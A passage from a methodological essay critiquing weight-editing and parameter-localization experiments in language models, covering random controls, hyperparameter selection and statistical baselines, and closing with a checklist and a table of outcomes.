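The same issues arise when researchers edit weights directly, without training. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, estimated how each column of a weight matrix affects the model's output words. They followed its effect through all the later layers and averaged over many prompts. For a concept such as astronomy, this gives a direction u in each matrix. They then picked the columns most involved with the concept and changed each column w in one of three ways:

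- **Ablation** removes part of the column that lies along u: w − αu(uᵀw).
- **Steering** adds the direction of a different concept.
- **Swapping** ablates one concept and steers toward another.

The tests covered 21 models and ten concepts, and edited between 0.05% and 5% of the columns. The results include only prompts that the unedited model had answered correctly. After one swap, Llama-3.2-3B gave biology as the astronomer William Herschel's field of expertise.

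The control used the same number of other columns from the same matrix, with similar lengths. Each was changed in a random direction, and the change was rescaled to be as long as the one it replaced. The chosen edits succeeded 30.82% of the time on average, and the random ones 3.13%.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of a column's length typically lies along a random direction. Without rescaling, a random ablation would therefore hardly change the column, and its failure would be uninformative. Because rescaling matches the lengths of the edits, their size alone can't explain the 30.82%.

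This was a real possibility because ablation counts as a success whenever the original answer is missing from the new text. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B stopped naming France as the location of the Grand Mosque of Paris but still put it in the 10th arrondissement. Random edits of equal size rarely passed even this lenient test.

The control changes the columns and the direction together, so it leaves open the more important question of whether the concept's direction would work just as well in random columns. Testing the concept's direction in random columns, and a random direction in the chosen columns, would separate the effects of location and direction. A random direction is also a weak comparison, because only about 1/64 of its length lies along u. The direction of an unrelated concept would be a harder test.

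The strength α also favored the chosen edits. Cui and colleagues selected it from six values based on how well those edits worked on the same ten concepts they later used for the comparison, then applied the same α to the random edits.

Finally, each combination of model, concept and type of edit had only one random draw. The average gap of 27.69 points combines many such draws, so a single unusual draw is unlikely to explain it. But for any one concept in any one model, the chosen edit has outperformed at most one random edit, which would happen half the time by chance. The combinations also share models, concepts and many of the same columns, so they are not independent repetitions. Cui and colleagues note that the gap does not measure how much repeated random controls would vary.

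Elsewhere in the paper, they did repeat the random draw. They grouped the columns by their effects on output words and computed a score from how poorly the group averages reproduce the weights. Across 48 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.904 with benchmark performance. When they shuffled the group labels 128 times, the correlation averaged 0.216 and never reached 0.904, giving a p-value of 1/129, or about 0.008.

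But grouping the columns by their raw weights, with no information about output words, gave a correlation of 0.800. The 95% interval for the difference between the two methods ran from −0.023 to 0.311, which includes zero. Random groups were easy to beat, and beating them did not show that the new method was better than a simple one. Comparisons of fine-tuning methods also need a simple baseline, such as training only the biases.

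### A checklist and a guide to the outcomes

- Decide what counts as success before training.
- Train equally many parameters of the same kind, and add a run with only the shared parts trainable.
- Draw random sets from the whole model, and again with the chosen set's share of each matrix.
- Tune the learning rate separately for each kind of set at each density.
- Use at least 20 random sets at the budgets that matter most.
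- Vary the budget until the chosen set fails.
- Include a simple selection rule that uses no data from the task.

With these precautions, the four possible outcomes of a training experiment have different meanings:

| Chosen set | Random sets | Interpretation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Work | Success is little evidence that the skill is in the chosen set | Whether a smaller budget separates them, and whether shared parts learned the task |
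| Works | Fail | The chosen set has some advantage at this budget | Whether random sets with the same layers also fail, and whether the chosen weights are easy to train on any task |
| Fails | Work | The selection rule picks weights that are hard to train in this way | Whether a much lower learning rate rescues the chosen set |
| Fails | Fail | The experiment gives no evidence about location | Whether full training works, and whether a larger budget or a different learning rate helps |
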